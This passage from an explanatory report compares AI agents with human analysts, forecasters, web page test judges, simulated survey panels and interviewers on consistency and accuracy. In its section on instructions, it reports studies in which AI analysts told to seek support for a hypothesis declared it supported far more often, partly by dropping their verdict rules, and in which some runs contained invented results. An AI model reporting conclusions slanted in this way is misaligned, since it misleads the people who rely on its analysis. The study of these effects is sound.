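| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Whether to ignore the direction of deviations | 17% |
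| Quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Trend as a constant amount or a constant percentage | 88% |
| Realised spread (the part of the gap that dealers keep) | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08% | 0.54 | Trend as a constant amount or a constant percentage | 21% |
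| Price impact of trades | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure of impact | 62% |

One choice explains most of the variation in estimates for the quoted spread, trading volume and price impact, but not for the other three questions. On four of the six questions, the spread of the agents' estimates was more than three times the standard error that a typical agent reported.

The agents agreed most where the instructions were precise. The instructions defined the quoted spread exactly, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. For market efficiency, the agents had to choose their own measure. Many used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price movement predicts the next. Agents that ignored whether the relationship was positive or negative typically found a yearly rise of 1.6%, while those that took this into account typically found a yearly fall of 0.6%.

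### Dollars or shares

The agents disagreed about whether trading volume had grown or shrunk because they measured it in two reasonable ways. Ninety measured it in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found that it had shrunk by about 4.6% a year.

Both answers were correct, because the fund's price had risen a great deal. Suppose people trade 100 million shares a day at $200 each in the first year, and 65 million a day at $500 each in the tenth. The number of shares traded each day falls by 35%, but their value rises by 62.5%, from $20 billion to $32.5 billion.

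A reader of a single report could not have told from its statistics that other reports disagreed, because all 150 estimates were statistically significant, though some showed growth and others decline. Averaging them wouldn't have helped, because the result, growth of about 1.8% a year, is true of neither dollars nor shares. The right measure depends on how the answer will be used. For example, a broker that charges a fee per share needs to know the number of shares, while one that charges a percentage needs to know their value.

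The choice of measure also varied by model. The Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares. This was occasion noise, because the same model with the same instructions was as likely to report growth as decline. Of the Opus agents, 80% chose dollars. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 34 of them counted shares, which reduced the spread from 10.7 points to 1.7. But someone who had used only Codex would probably not have noticed that the question was ambiguous.

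In their March paper, Gao and Xiao argue that developers should preserve this kind of variation in models meant for research, because it shows which questions are unclear. That makes sense when an organisation is exploring a new question. A monthly sales report needs the same definition every time, so the organisation should put that definition in the instructions.

### Review and imitation

Organisations often try to catch bad analysis by having a colleague review it. Gao and Xiao had two AI reviewers criticise each agent's report and then let the agent revise it. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of their results changed by less than 11% on every question. On trading volume, 41% of the agents moved closer to the middle of the group and 40% moved further away. Each agent had received different criticisms, so they had no common reason to move in the same direction.

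Next, every agent saw the five reports the reviewers had rated highest. The spread then fell by 80% to 99% within several groups of agents that used the same measure. Much of this was imitation. Four of the five top reports used the same measure of price impact, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%.

The top reports disagreed on how to measure trading volume. Two used shares, two used dollars and one used the number of trades. Agents switched between shares and dollars in both directions, which no argument about how to measure volume could justify. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars.

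Because so many agents switched measures, the overall spread fell on only three of the six questions. It stayed the same for trading volume and rose on the other two. It more than doubled for market efficiency, because other agents adopted a new method from the top reports but applied it in different ways.

The 164 human teams had gone through a similar process, and their spread fell by 47% over four rounds. Their data and most of their questions differed from the AI agents', so this doesn't prove that people respond better to criticism. But if a company lets its AI agents read one another's reports, it shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation.

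### Whether AI analysts vary less than people

In the closest comparison, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the task that the 164 finance teams had done and collected 158 runs. On five of the six hypotheses, the middle 80% of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of the human estimates. On the sixth, which concerned the types of order clients placed, the AI range was about 48 times as wide as the human range.

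The AI estimates were usually closer together because the runs used fewer methods. For the two hypotheses that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, all 158 runs estimated the change by fitting a trend line, which only about 35% of the human teams did. None of the runs treated outliers, whereas about a third of the human teams did.

A narrower range isn't necessarily closer to the truth. On the more complex hypotheses, the typical AI estimate differed from the typical human one, and nobody knows which was right. The AI runs probably did better by avoiding a method that most human teams used. Those teams averaged relative changes, which can seriously distort a yearly trend when the analyst compounds daily figures. The data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 had to write its code from a description without seeing them. That may help explain why it never dealt with outliers.

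Alizadeh and colleagues found more variety when agents could work with the data directly. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more varied. The conclusion about Codex holds for the number of analyses but less well for their content. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, pairs of Codex analyses had a median similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for pairs of human analyses or pairs of Claude Code analyses.

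AI analysts may therefore vary more or less than people, depending on the model, the question and how much they can explore. A company that replaces its analysts with an agent can't assume that it has reduced the noise.

### Telling the analyst what to find

AI analysts also respond to what the client seems to want. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses from four models on three datasets, including the one about red cards. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 67% of the runs. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on AI analysts, gives the study's pass rate as 86%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

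The instructions gave each analyst one of five personas. At one extreme, they described the hypothesis as implausible, and at the other they encouraged the analyst to keep trying different analyses until one supported it, a practice known as p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points for data on television news and political views, and by 66 points for data from a trial of AI help with programming.

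The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the p-hacking persona, compared with 23% from the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. A manager who says "I think the campaign worked" therefore has less reason to worry than one who says "find me evidence that the campaign worked".

Alizadeh and colleagues found that such an instruction changed Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates. They told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under neutral instructions. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference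 that could be due to chance. Codex supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, compared with 3 under neutral instructions.

Most of Claude Code's change came from leaving out a rule for reaching a verdict. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans included one, such as to accept the hypothesis only if at least four of six outcomes showed a significant decline. Under the new instruction, 8 of 20 did. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule.

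Claude Code was following its instructions, so this was not a malfunction, but it is a problem for readers who get the conclusion without the instruction or the estimates. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data. A manager can also write down the rule for reaching a verdict before the analysis starts, then personally apply it to the estimates.

Evidence is mixed on whether stated beliefs affect agents' analyses. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the agents' estimates and verdicts did not change significantly. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields ranging from political science to biology. It is therefore safer to keep hunches out of the instructions.

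### Mapping the defensible analyses

An organisation can run every defensible combination of analysis choices, instead of asking many analysts to choose, and see how many lead to the same conclusion. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. Four choices with three options each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 analyses. The work used to take too much labour for most research teams, and the study with 164 finance teams took about 27 person-years.

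Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that tests a result under different analysis choices. One agent reproduces the original result, and a second lists the possible choices. A third rejects indefensible ones and sets the significance test before anyone has seen a result. A fourth runs the remaining combinations, and a fifth checks the code. In ten trials, the checks found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major errors.

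Those trials used ten published studies from a management journal. Analysing each one cost $28 to $96 and took two to five hours of agent time. For one paper, all 216 versions of the analysis agreed with the published direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size. For another, only 22% agreed with the published direction. Five of the papers stated that a particular choice or check posed no problem, but their own data did not support this.

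In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), the same researchers, Gao and Xiao, then applied the method to 324 finance papers, covering 62,409 versions of their analyses. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of the versions kept that direction, but only 25% kept both the direction and statistical significance. In 16% of these papers, the result depended on a single analytical choice, with the claim holding in at least half of the versions under one option and in no more than a tenth under another.

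These figures probably make the papers look weaker than they are. The agents had to rebuild the data for most of the papers and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. A real effect can also lose statistical significance when an alternative measure is less precise. Gao and Xiao say that a credible study's result need not hold in every defensible version of the analysis.

Somebody still has to judge which versions are defensible, and that judgement is noisy too. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process on the ten management papers, it reached the same overall verdict on six. For one of the other four, it found support in 46% of versions, compared with the original system's 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol had not proposed an adjustment that the original system applied in every version.

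A map can also omit choices that nobody thought to list. Bertran and colleagues compared their agents' choices with a fixed list, and *ForkSCOPE* points out that about a third of 1,120 items were not on it and that at least one of these changed a conclusion. Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models. An organisation should also ask the people who know the data, since all 150 agents in the market experiment overlooked a method that 58% of the human finance teams had used.

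### From research to business

None of these experiments used a company's ordinary internal reports, so the percentages may not apply to such reports. The mechanism should still apply, because business terms are at least as ambiguous as "trading volume". Suppose a software company wants to know whether a new support team has reduced cancellations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers who cancelled | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
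| Trial users who cancelled | 100 of 200 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All users who cancelled | 150 of 1,200 (12.5%) | 85 of 1,050 (8.1%) |

An analyst who counts all users will report that the cancellation rate fell by about a third, while one who counts only paying customers will report that it rose by a fifth. The overall rate fell because the company had fewer trial users, who cancel much more often.

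A manager who asks for one analysis will get one of these answers and may never learn about the other. A good human analyst might ask which customers the manager means, but the agents in these experiments could not ask anyone. An agent can easily restore that step by listing the possible definitions before it calculates anything. The manager can then choose the one that fits the decision and ask which of the remaining choices would change the answer.

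Businesses have one advantage over researchers because they ask many of the same questions every month. Once a company has settled who counts as a customer, it can use that definition in every later report. But mapping can't repair the data. If the records leave out customers who cancelled by telephone, every version of the analysis will be wrong in the same way.

A full map isn't worthwhile for every question, but tens of dollars is little to spend before closing a department or changing a price. If nearly all the defensible versions point the same way, the manager can act with more confidence. If they disagree, the manager should find out which choice causes the disagreement. Sometimes, as with dollars and shares, the manager can settle it by saying what the answer will be used for. Otherwise the company needs better data, perhaps from a trial, to answer the question.

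## Marketing: predicting what customers will do

Marketing departments have to predict how much customers will buy, which version of a web page will sell more, and whether people would want a product that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can eventually check the first two kinds of prediction against sales records and experiments, so they can compare people and AI on accuracy as well as consistency. For new products, they often have only surveys of what people say they would buy.

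### Adjusting sales forecasts

A company with hundreds of products usually uses software to forecast demand for each one from its past sales. Employees called demand planners then change some of the forecasts, for instance because they know a promotion is coming. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. The planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

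The effect depended heavily on whether the adjustment raised or lowered the forecast. The table gives figures from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies. Each error is the gap between the forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
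|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When planners at the manufacturers lowered a forecast, the average error fell by about 20 percentage points. When they raised one, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose by more than 10 points, so a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. After 34% of the increases, sales came in below the software's original forecast, so raising it at all was a mistake.

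When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by less than the median amount, they had the direction right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 74% for larger increases. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that people need a good reason to risk a large change, but make small ones partly to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, before everyone gets tired. If so, a product's forecast depends partly on its place on the agenda, which is occasion noise.

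Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor record of upward adjustments on optimism, which planners pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. Optimism is a bias, so averaging several planners' forecasts would not remove it. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward adjustments would have increased the manufacturers' accuracy gain from 3.6 percentage points to over 20, but the 20 is an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, as the 3.6 is, the gain would have been about 9 points.

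The retailer's planners look worst in the table, but they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, so they deliberately set their figures above the most likely sales. The company still called these figures forecasts, and other managers could easily have mistaken them for expected sales.

Planners did little better in later data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half the products, and the paper found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias did improve the adjusted forecasts.

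### Averaging a manager with a model

A company can also combine separate forecasts from a model and a manager. Blattberg and Hoch tested this on five business forecasting problems in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). The combined forecast beat either one alone on all five. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. The simplest combination, which the paper uses as its subtitle, is 50% model and 50% manager.

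Like pooling other opinions, averaging the model's and the manager's forecasts works best when their errors differ. Suppose the model predicts sales of 1,000 units and the manager predicts 1,400. If customers buy 1,150, the model is off by 150 and the manager by 250, but the average forecast is off by only 50.

Averaging does worse if the manager knows something definite. If a customer has already ordered an extra 400 units, an average of the two forecasts includes only half the order. It makes sense to add known facts to the forecast in full and use averaging only for vaguer impressions.

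If planners have already seen the software's forecast, averaging it with theirs halves their adjustments. At the three manufacturers, this would have limited the damage from misguided increases. But it would have made many decreases less useful, because 47% of them were in the right direction and already too small. A company with good records can do better by working out separately how much to trust upward and downward adjustments.

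### Planners and AI forecasts

The four companies used simple statistical methods. Many firms now forecast with machine learning, which leaves planners less to correct. One research team analysed 30 million forecasts that an AI provider made for a large European grocery retailer. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, and again attributes this to optimism.

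Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, followed 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months. Forecast errors fell as staff relied more on a new AI system, and overriding the system increased errors. But the system's forecasts and the bakery's sales both shrank over time. A shop that bakes 80 loaves can sell at most 80, however many customers want one, so a forecast that is too low can appear perfectly accurate.

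Profit is therefore a better test than accuracy, and two experiments at car parts retailers measured it. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but increased it on products whose sales were still growing. In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants could instead change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation.

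One explanation is that merchants sometimes know demand is about to change but are not good at working out how much stock to hold. The experiments don't prove this, because they may have differed in other ways. Still, a retailer that wants to use its merchants' knowledge has better evidence for letting them change the forecast than for letting them change the final decision.

In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. Planners made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts than to the traditional model's, and they reacted more strongly to poor performance when it came from the AI. They made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. The study measured how much planners changed the forecasts, so it doesn't establish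 whether the changes helped.

Planners could also do less of the work. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) presents a method that minimises their involvement. The method performed about as well as more traditional ones and, in an online experiment, made planning 38% more time-efficient.

A language model can also make the adjustments itself. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this at the travel company Trip.com. A forecasting model called TimesFM first predicts daily ticket sales from past sales. An AI agent then looks up holidays and similar periods in earlier years, and raises, lowers or replaces the forecast for particular dates. The agent can't alter the past data or the original forecast, and the system records each change with the evidence for it. By contrast, Fildes and Goodwin found that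 none of the companies they observed effectively collected the reasons for their human planners' adjustments.

Liao and colleagues tested the agent on only one Chinese air route and one holiday, the Spring Festival in February 2026. The average error was 263% for TimesFM alone, 156% for Prophet, a statistical program that had holiday information, and 33% for the agent. TimesFM had no information about the holiday, which any planner in China would have known about. The agent can supply obvious missing context, but no human planner took part, so whether it does this better than a competent planner is untested.

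### Choosing the better web page

Companies often test a new web page by randomly showing each visitor either the current page (A) or the new one (B) and comparing how many people buy. Because visitors are assigned at random, any difference beyond chance must come from the page. Suppose 10,000 people see each page, and 300 buy from A and 360 from B. If the two pages were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in only about 2% of tests. If 320 people had bought from B, the figure would be 41%, and the company could not tell which page was better.

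Professionals are bad at predicting the results of these tests. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, cites a survey by the experimentation specialist Ron Kohavi in which more than 200 professionals tried to predict the results of eight real tests. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, and nobody got the six needed to win a prize. Dooskin describes this as chance level, which is true only if people had three options, presumably A, B and no clear difference. Guessing between two options would average four correct answers.

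Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of web page tests and so has a commercial interest in the results. The paper reports many failures, which makes it more credible than ordinary marketing. But most of its evidence comes from an unnamed agency's private case library, which outsiders can't freely check.

Squoosh asked 15 experts to predict which version had won in each of 50 tests with a clear winner. Each expert had at least two years' experience of such tests. Version A had won half of the tests and version B the other half. The experts were right 48.5% of the time (kappa −0.03), but they agreed with one another fairly well (average kappa 0.53). Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and their most confident answers were no more accurate than the rest.

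AI judges agreed with one another even more. Squoosh had Gemini 3 Flash compare screenshots of both versions and vote 16 to 20 times on each test. On 159 tests, its majority verdicts agreed with those of the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro at a kappa of 0.74, and with its own verdicts under different instructions at 0.88. Agreement with the actual winners was only about 0.2. On a larger set of 330 tests, Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the winners was 0.14, or 0.11 when Squoosh counted only tests with statistically significant results. The 0.11 may be due to chance.

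This is slightly above the experts' score, but the experts judged a different set of tests. They judged only 50, so their true kappa could be as high as 0.17. The results therefore don't show that AI predicts web page tests better than people do.

Dooskin thinks experts and models share folk wisdom about what makes a page sell. In one test, all 36 AI votes favoured an interactive sign-up process, but the plain sign-up page won. Squoosh also tried predicting winners from how often similar changes had succeeded before, but this did no better than chance (kappa 0.015). If the same change helps on one site and hurts on another, experience of web page tests may teach people very little.

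### How 76% accuracy can be worse than chance

Companies usually test changes they expect to work, and agencies like to publish their successes. The new version had won 76% of the clear results in the library Squoosh used, so a program that always chose B would be right about three quarters of the time without looking at a page. One group of 33 tests was even more lopsided:

| | B won | A won |
|---|---|---|
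| AI chose B | 25 | 2 |
| AI chose A | 6 | 0 |

The AI was right on 25 of 33 tests (75.8%). But it chose A six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that A won. Always choosing B would have been right on 31 tests (93.9%).

Kappa takes this into account. The AI chose B in 27 of 33 cases, and B won 31 of 33. If the AI had chosen at random in the same proportions, it would have been right 78.0% of the time on average: (27/33) × (31/33) + (6/33) × (2/33) = 0.780. Its actual accuracy was 75.8%, so kappa is (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.10, slightly worse than chance. A company considering such a product should ask how often always choosing the new page would have been right.

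### Letting the adviser abstain

An adviser that is often wrong can still be useful if it abstains when its confidence is low. Squoosh measured confidence by the split of the votes and named a winner only if the margin was at least 60% of the votes, such as 16 to 4. With this rule, it answered 49% of the tests. Among tests with statistically significant results, its kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

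That gain would be worthwhile if it were real, but Squoosh chose this threshold after seeing the results for it and three alternatives, one of which was no threshold. If larger margins indicated greater accuracy, stricter thresholds should also have raised kappa further, but kappa fell to 0.27 when the margin had to be 80% and to 0.17 when the votes had to be unanimous. All of these estimates are imprecise, so both the gain and the decline could be due to chance.

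Squoosh then tried to confirm the benefit on 109 tests it had set aside, using rules fixed in advance. The rules required the system to be unanimous, which it was on 33 tests. Its kappa on those 33, which are the ones in the table, was −0.10. Squoosh estimated that a proper confirmation needed at least 140 unanimous answers, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the gain. The company has planned a larger trial with data from another company.

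The unanimous answers were repeatable, matching those from an earlier run on all 31 tests where that run was also unanimous. But asking a model 20 times mainly measures how consistent its answers are, and in this study 16 votes gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Before a company relies on abstention, it needs to check that its adviser is more accurate on the cases it answers than it would have been on the cases it skips.

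### Simulated customers

Companies often survey people about a new product before developing it. They typically ask how likely people are to buy it, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether language models could answer instead. The researchers, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, had data from 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 American participants.

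When they asked GPT-4o for a number directly, it nearly always chose the middle of the scale, while most real customers chose 4 or 5. They got more realistic results with the following method:

1. Tell the model to play a customer of a particular age, gender, income and so on, matching a real participant.
2. Show it the product description and ask how likely it is to buy the product. It replies with a short text, such as "I'd probably buy it."
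3. Have another program turn the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. Measure how similar the reply is to each statement.
5. Subtract the lowest similarity from all five, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a probability for each rating.

For example, suppose the similarities to the reference statements for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.70. Subtracting the lowest, 0.60, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.32. Dividing by 0.32 gives probabilities of 0%, 6%, 16%, 47% and 31%, and an average rating of 4.0. Maier and colleagues repeat this with six sets of reference statements and average the results over all the simulated customers.

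To see how well the method distinguished popular products from unpopular ones, the researchers compared it with the consistency of real panels. They measured that consistency by splitting each panel in half at random 2,000 times, rather than asking the same people twice, and calculating how closely the two halves' average ratings correlated across the 57 products. The simulated panels' correlation with real people was 90% as high as the correlation between the halves, compared with about 80% for direct ratings.

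The 90% slightly overstates the simulated panel's performance, because a predictor can score higher than the correlation between two halves. Both halves contain noise from the choice of participants, and a simulated panel can have much less. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.7, so that the simulated panel scores 0.63. A perfect predictor with no noise of its own would score √0.7, or about 0.84, and 0.63 is only 75% of that.

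Realistic answers can also be misleading. When Maier and colleagues left out all personal details, simulated customers based on Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a spread of ratings even closer to that of real customers, but their score for telling the products apart fell from 92% to 50%. A manager who compared only the spread of ratings would have chosen the worse version.

The method reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but differences by gender and region less well. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on others. They expect it to fail for unfamiliar kinds of product, because the models' training data probably includes many discussions of toothpaste but very few of something new. The biggest limitation is that the study compared simulated answers with what people said they would buy, which can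 differ from what they actually buy.

### More accurate or only more uniform

The case for AI being more accurate than people is strongest in sales forecasting. Shops get new sales figures for every product each week, so the software has plenty of outcomes to learn from. Planners who change its forecasts on a hunch usually don't improve them, but they can help when they know about a specific event that is missing from the software's data.

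Using AI models to judge web pages has so far only made opinions more uniform. A marketing team that let one model choose its pages would argue less, but it would have no good evidence that its choices were better. If the team also stopped testing the designs the model rated poorly, it would never find out which of them would have won. The team can use the model to decide which designs to test first, as long as it regularly tests some of the low-rated ones too.

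Simulated customers can make early product rankings more consistent, because the result no longer depends on who happened to join the panel. For familiar products, the rankings also resemble those from real surveys. To test whether the rankings predict sales, a company could have a simulated panel rank products it has already launched and compare the ranking with actual sales. The launches should be too recent to be in the model's training data.

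## Management: rating people and choosing between options

Hiring and strategy decisions are harder to check than sales forecasts. When companies check these decisions at all, they mostly compare them with other managers' opinions, which are noisy too.

### Performance ratings

Many companies ask a manager's bosses, peers and subordinates to rate the manager's work. In *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) used such ratings to estimate how much a score depends on who gives it. Their data covered 4,492 managers in two groups. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

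A single rating depends more on who gives it than on the performance of the person being rated. The individual rater's tendencies explained 62% of the variation in ratings in one group and 53% in the other. The managers' performance, as far as the raters agreed on it, explained only 21% and 25%. Most of the rest was random error.

The rater's share combines level noise and pattern noise, and averaging ratings from several raters reduces both. If performance explains 21% of the variation in one rating, and everything else varies independently between raters, performance explains about 52% of the variation in the average of four raters' ratings.

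However, some of the disagreement may be informative, because a boss and a subordinate see different parts of a manager's work. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) used a statistical model in which raters at the same level could share a view. In that model, the rater's position explained much more of the variation in ratings than Scullen, Mount and Goff had found, and general performance explained much less. One boss's rating would then contain even less information about general performance than the earlier estimate suggested, so these results don't support using it alone to set somebody's pay.

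An AI system that learns from past ratings would also learn any preference that most of the raters share, such as a liking for people who stay late at the office.

### Interviews

Interviewers agree more when they interview an applicant together than when they do so separately. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined earlier research and found an average correlation of 0.74 between the scores of interviewers on the same panel, compared with 0.44 for interviewers who met the applicant separately. If scores follow a bell curve, two panel members would disagree on which of two applicants was better about 24% of the time, and two separate interviewers about 35% of the time.

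Members of an interview panel may influence one another, which would make them agree more. They also hear the same answers, while separate interviewers ask different questions and get different answers. Some of the noise in hiring therefore probably arises during the interview, before anyone rates the candidate.

An employer could try to reduce that part of the noise by having an AI system conduct the interviews while people still decide whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications, with 40,103 going to an AI voice agent for interview, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and the rest to a group that could choose between the two.

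The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The AI only collected evidence and made no recommendation, so it wasn't an adviser in the usual sense.

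| Out of every 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Led to a job start | 56 | 66 |
| Led to a job that lasted at least a month | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, the AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more job starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. With samples this large, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 48% predicted that retention would be worse after AI interviews, and only 13% predicted that it would be better.

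The AI interviews produced more hires, and those hires were as likely to stay as the others. Among people who started the job, 82% stayed for a month in both groups (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). This is valuable to a firm that struggles to fill jobs, and it suggests that recruiters had not simply lowered their standards. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary by Jabarian's university, reports that among people who started the job, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. In the paper, the 6% refers to people who had accepted an offer, some of whom never turned up.

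### Whether the AI interviews were more consistent

The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, and the recruiters covered 5.5. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI's interviews as more structured and consistent. They argue that when recruiters each interview in their own way, the differences between them add noise to the evidence. They also report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

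The only figures on consistency are second-hand, from *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned blog post about the experiment. It gives a correlation for topic order of 0.53 in the AI's interviews and 0.33 in the recruiters'. For similarity to the guide's questions, the AI scored 0.59 and the recruiters 0.43. The post also misreports the higher retention rate as people staying "18% longer", so its numbers need checking against the paper. If they are right, the AI's interviews were more uniform than the recruiters' but still far from identical.

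The AI also failed in ways that recruiters don't. It had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI.

Consistency may not fully explain the extra hires. Recruiters ended far more interviews early than the AI did when an applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, and the AI may have let more of these people continue. Recruiters also judged the applicants in both groups, but only in one had they done the interviews themselves. They gave fewer low scores when the AI had done the interview, and put more weight on the language test. Part of the gain could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant, which a firm can do without AI. Testing this would require another group of applicants, with one recruiter interviewing and a different one deciding.

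Nobody interviewed the same applicant twice, so the experiment doesn't measure how much noise the AI removed. The firm could measure part of this with little extra work by having two recruiters judge each of a sample of its recorded interviews, then comparing how often they disagree when the interviewer was the AI and when it was a third recruiter.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and these applicants had lower test scores on average. An employer that offers this choice therefore can't tell which interviewer works better by comparing the two groups.

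Jabarian told Chicago Booth that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent interview can still reward a way of talking that has nothing to do with the job. This matters less when hiring for call centres, where talking well is the job, than when hiring accountants. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance and the firm had no role in the analysis. An employer that wants to copy the method has to check how employment law treats screening software.

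### Agreeing with the experts

Choosing a strategy is harder to study than hiring because companies make fewer such choices and the results take longer to appear. Researchers have therefore often used expert opinion as the standard instead of results. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models compare business models (plans for how a company will make money). They used 60 plans written by AI and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers pooled evaluations from different language models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

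Pooling evidently removed a good deal of noise, but agreement with experts doesn't show that the rankings were right. Suppose the experts' ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the profits the companies eventually make. A model that reproduces that ranking exactly will also have a correlation of 0.3 with profits. A model that predicts profits much better would have to rank the companies differently, so it would score lower on agreement with the experts. Experts can also agree and all be wrong, like the specialists who predicted the results of web page tests no better than chance.

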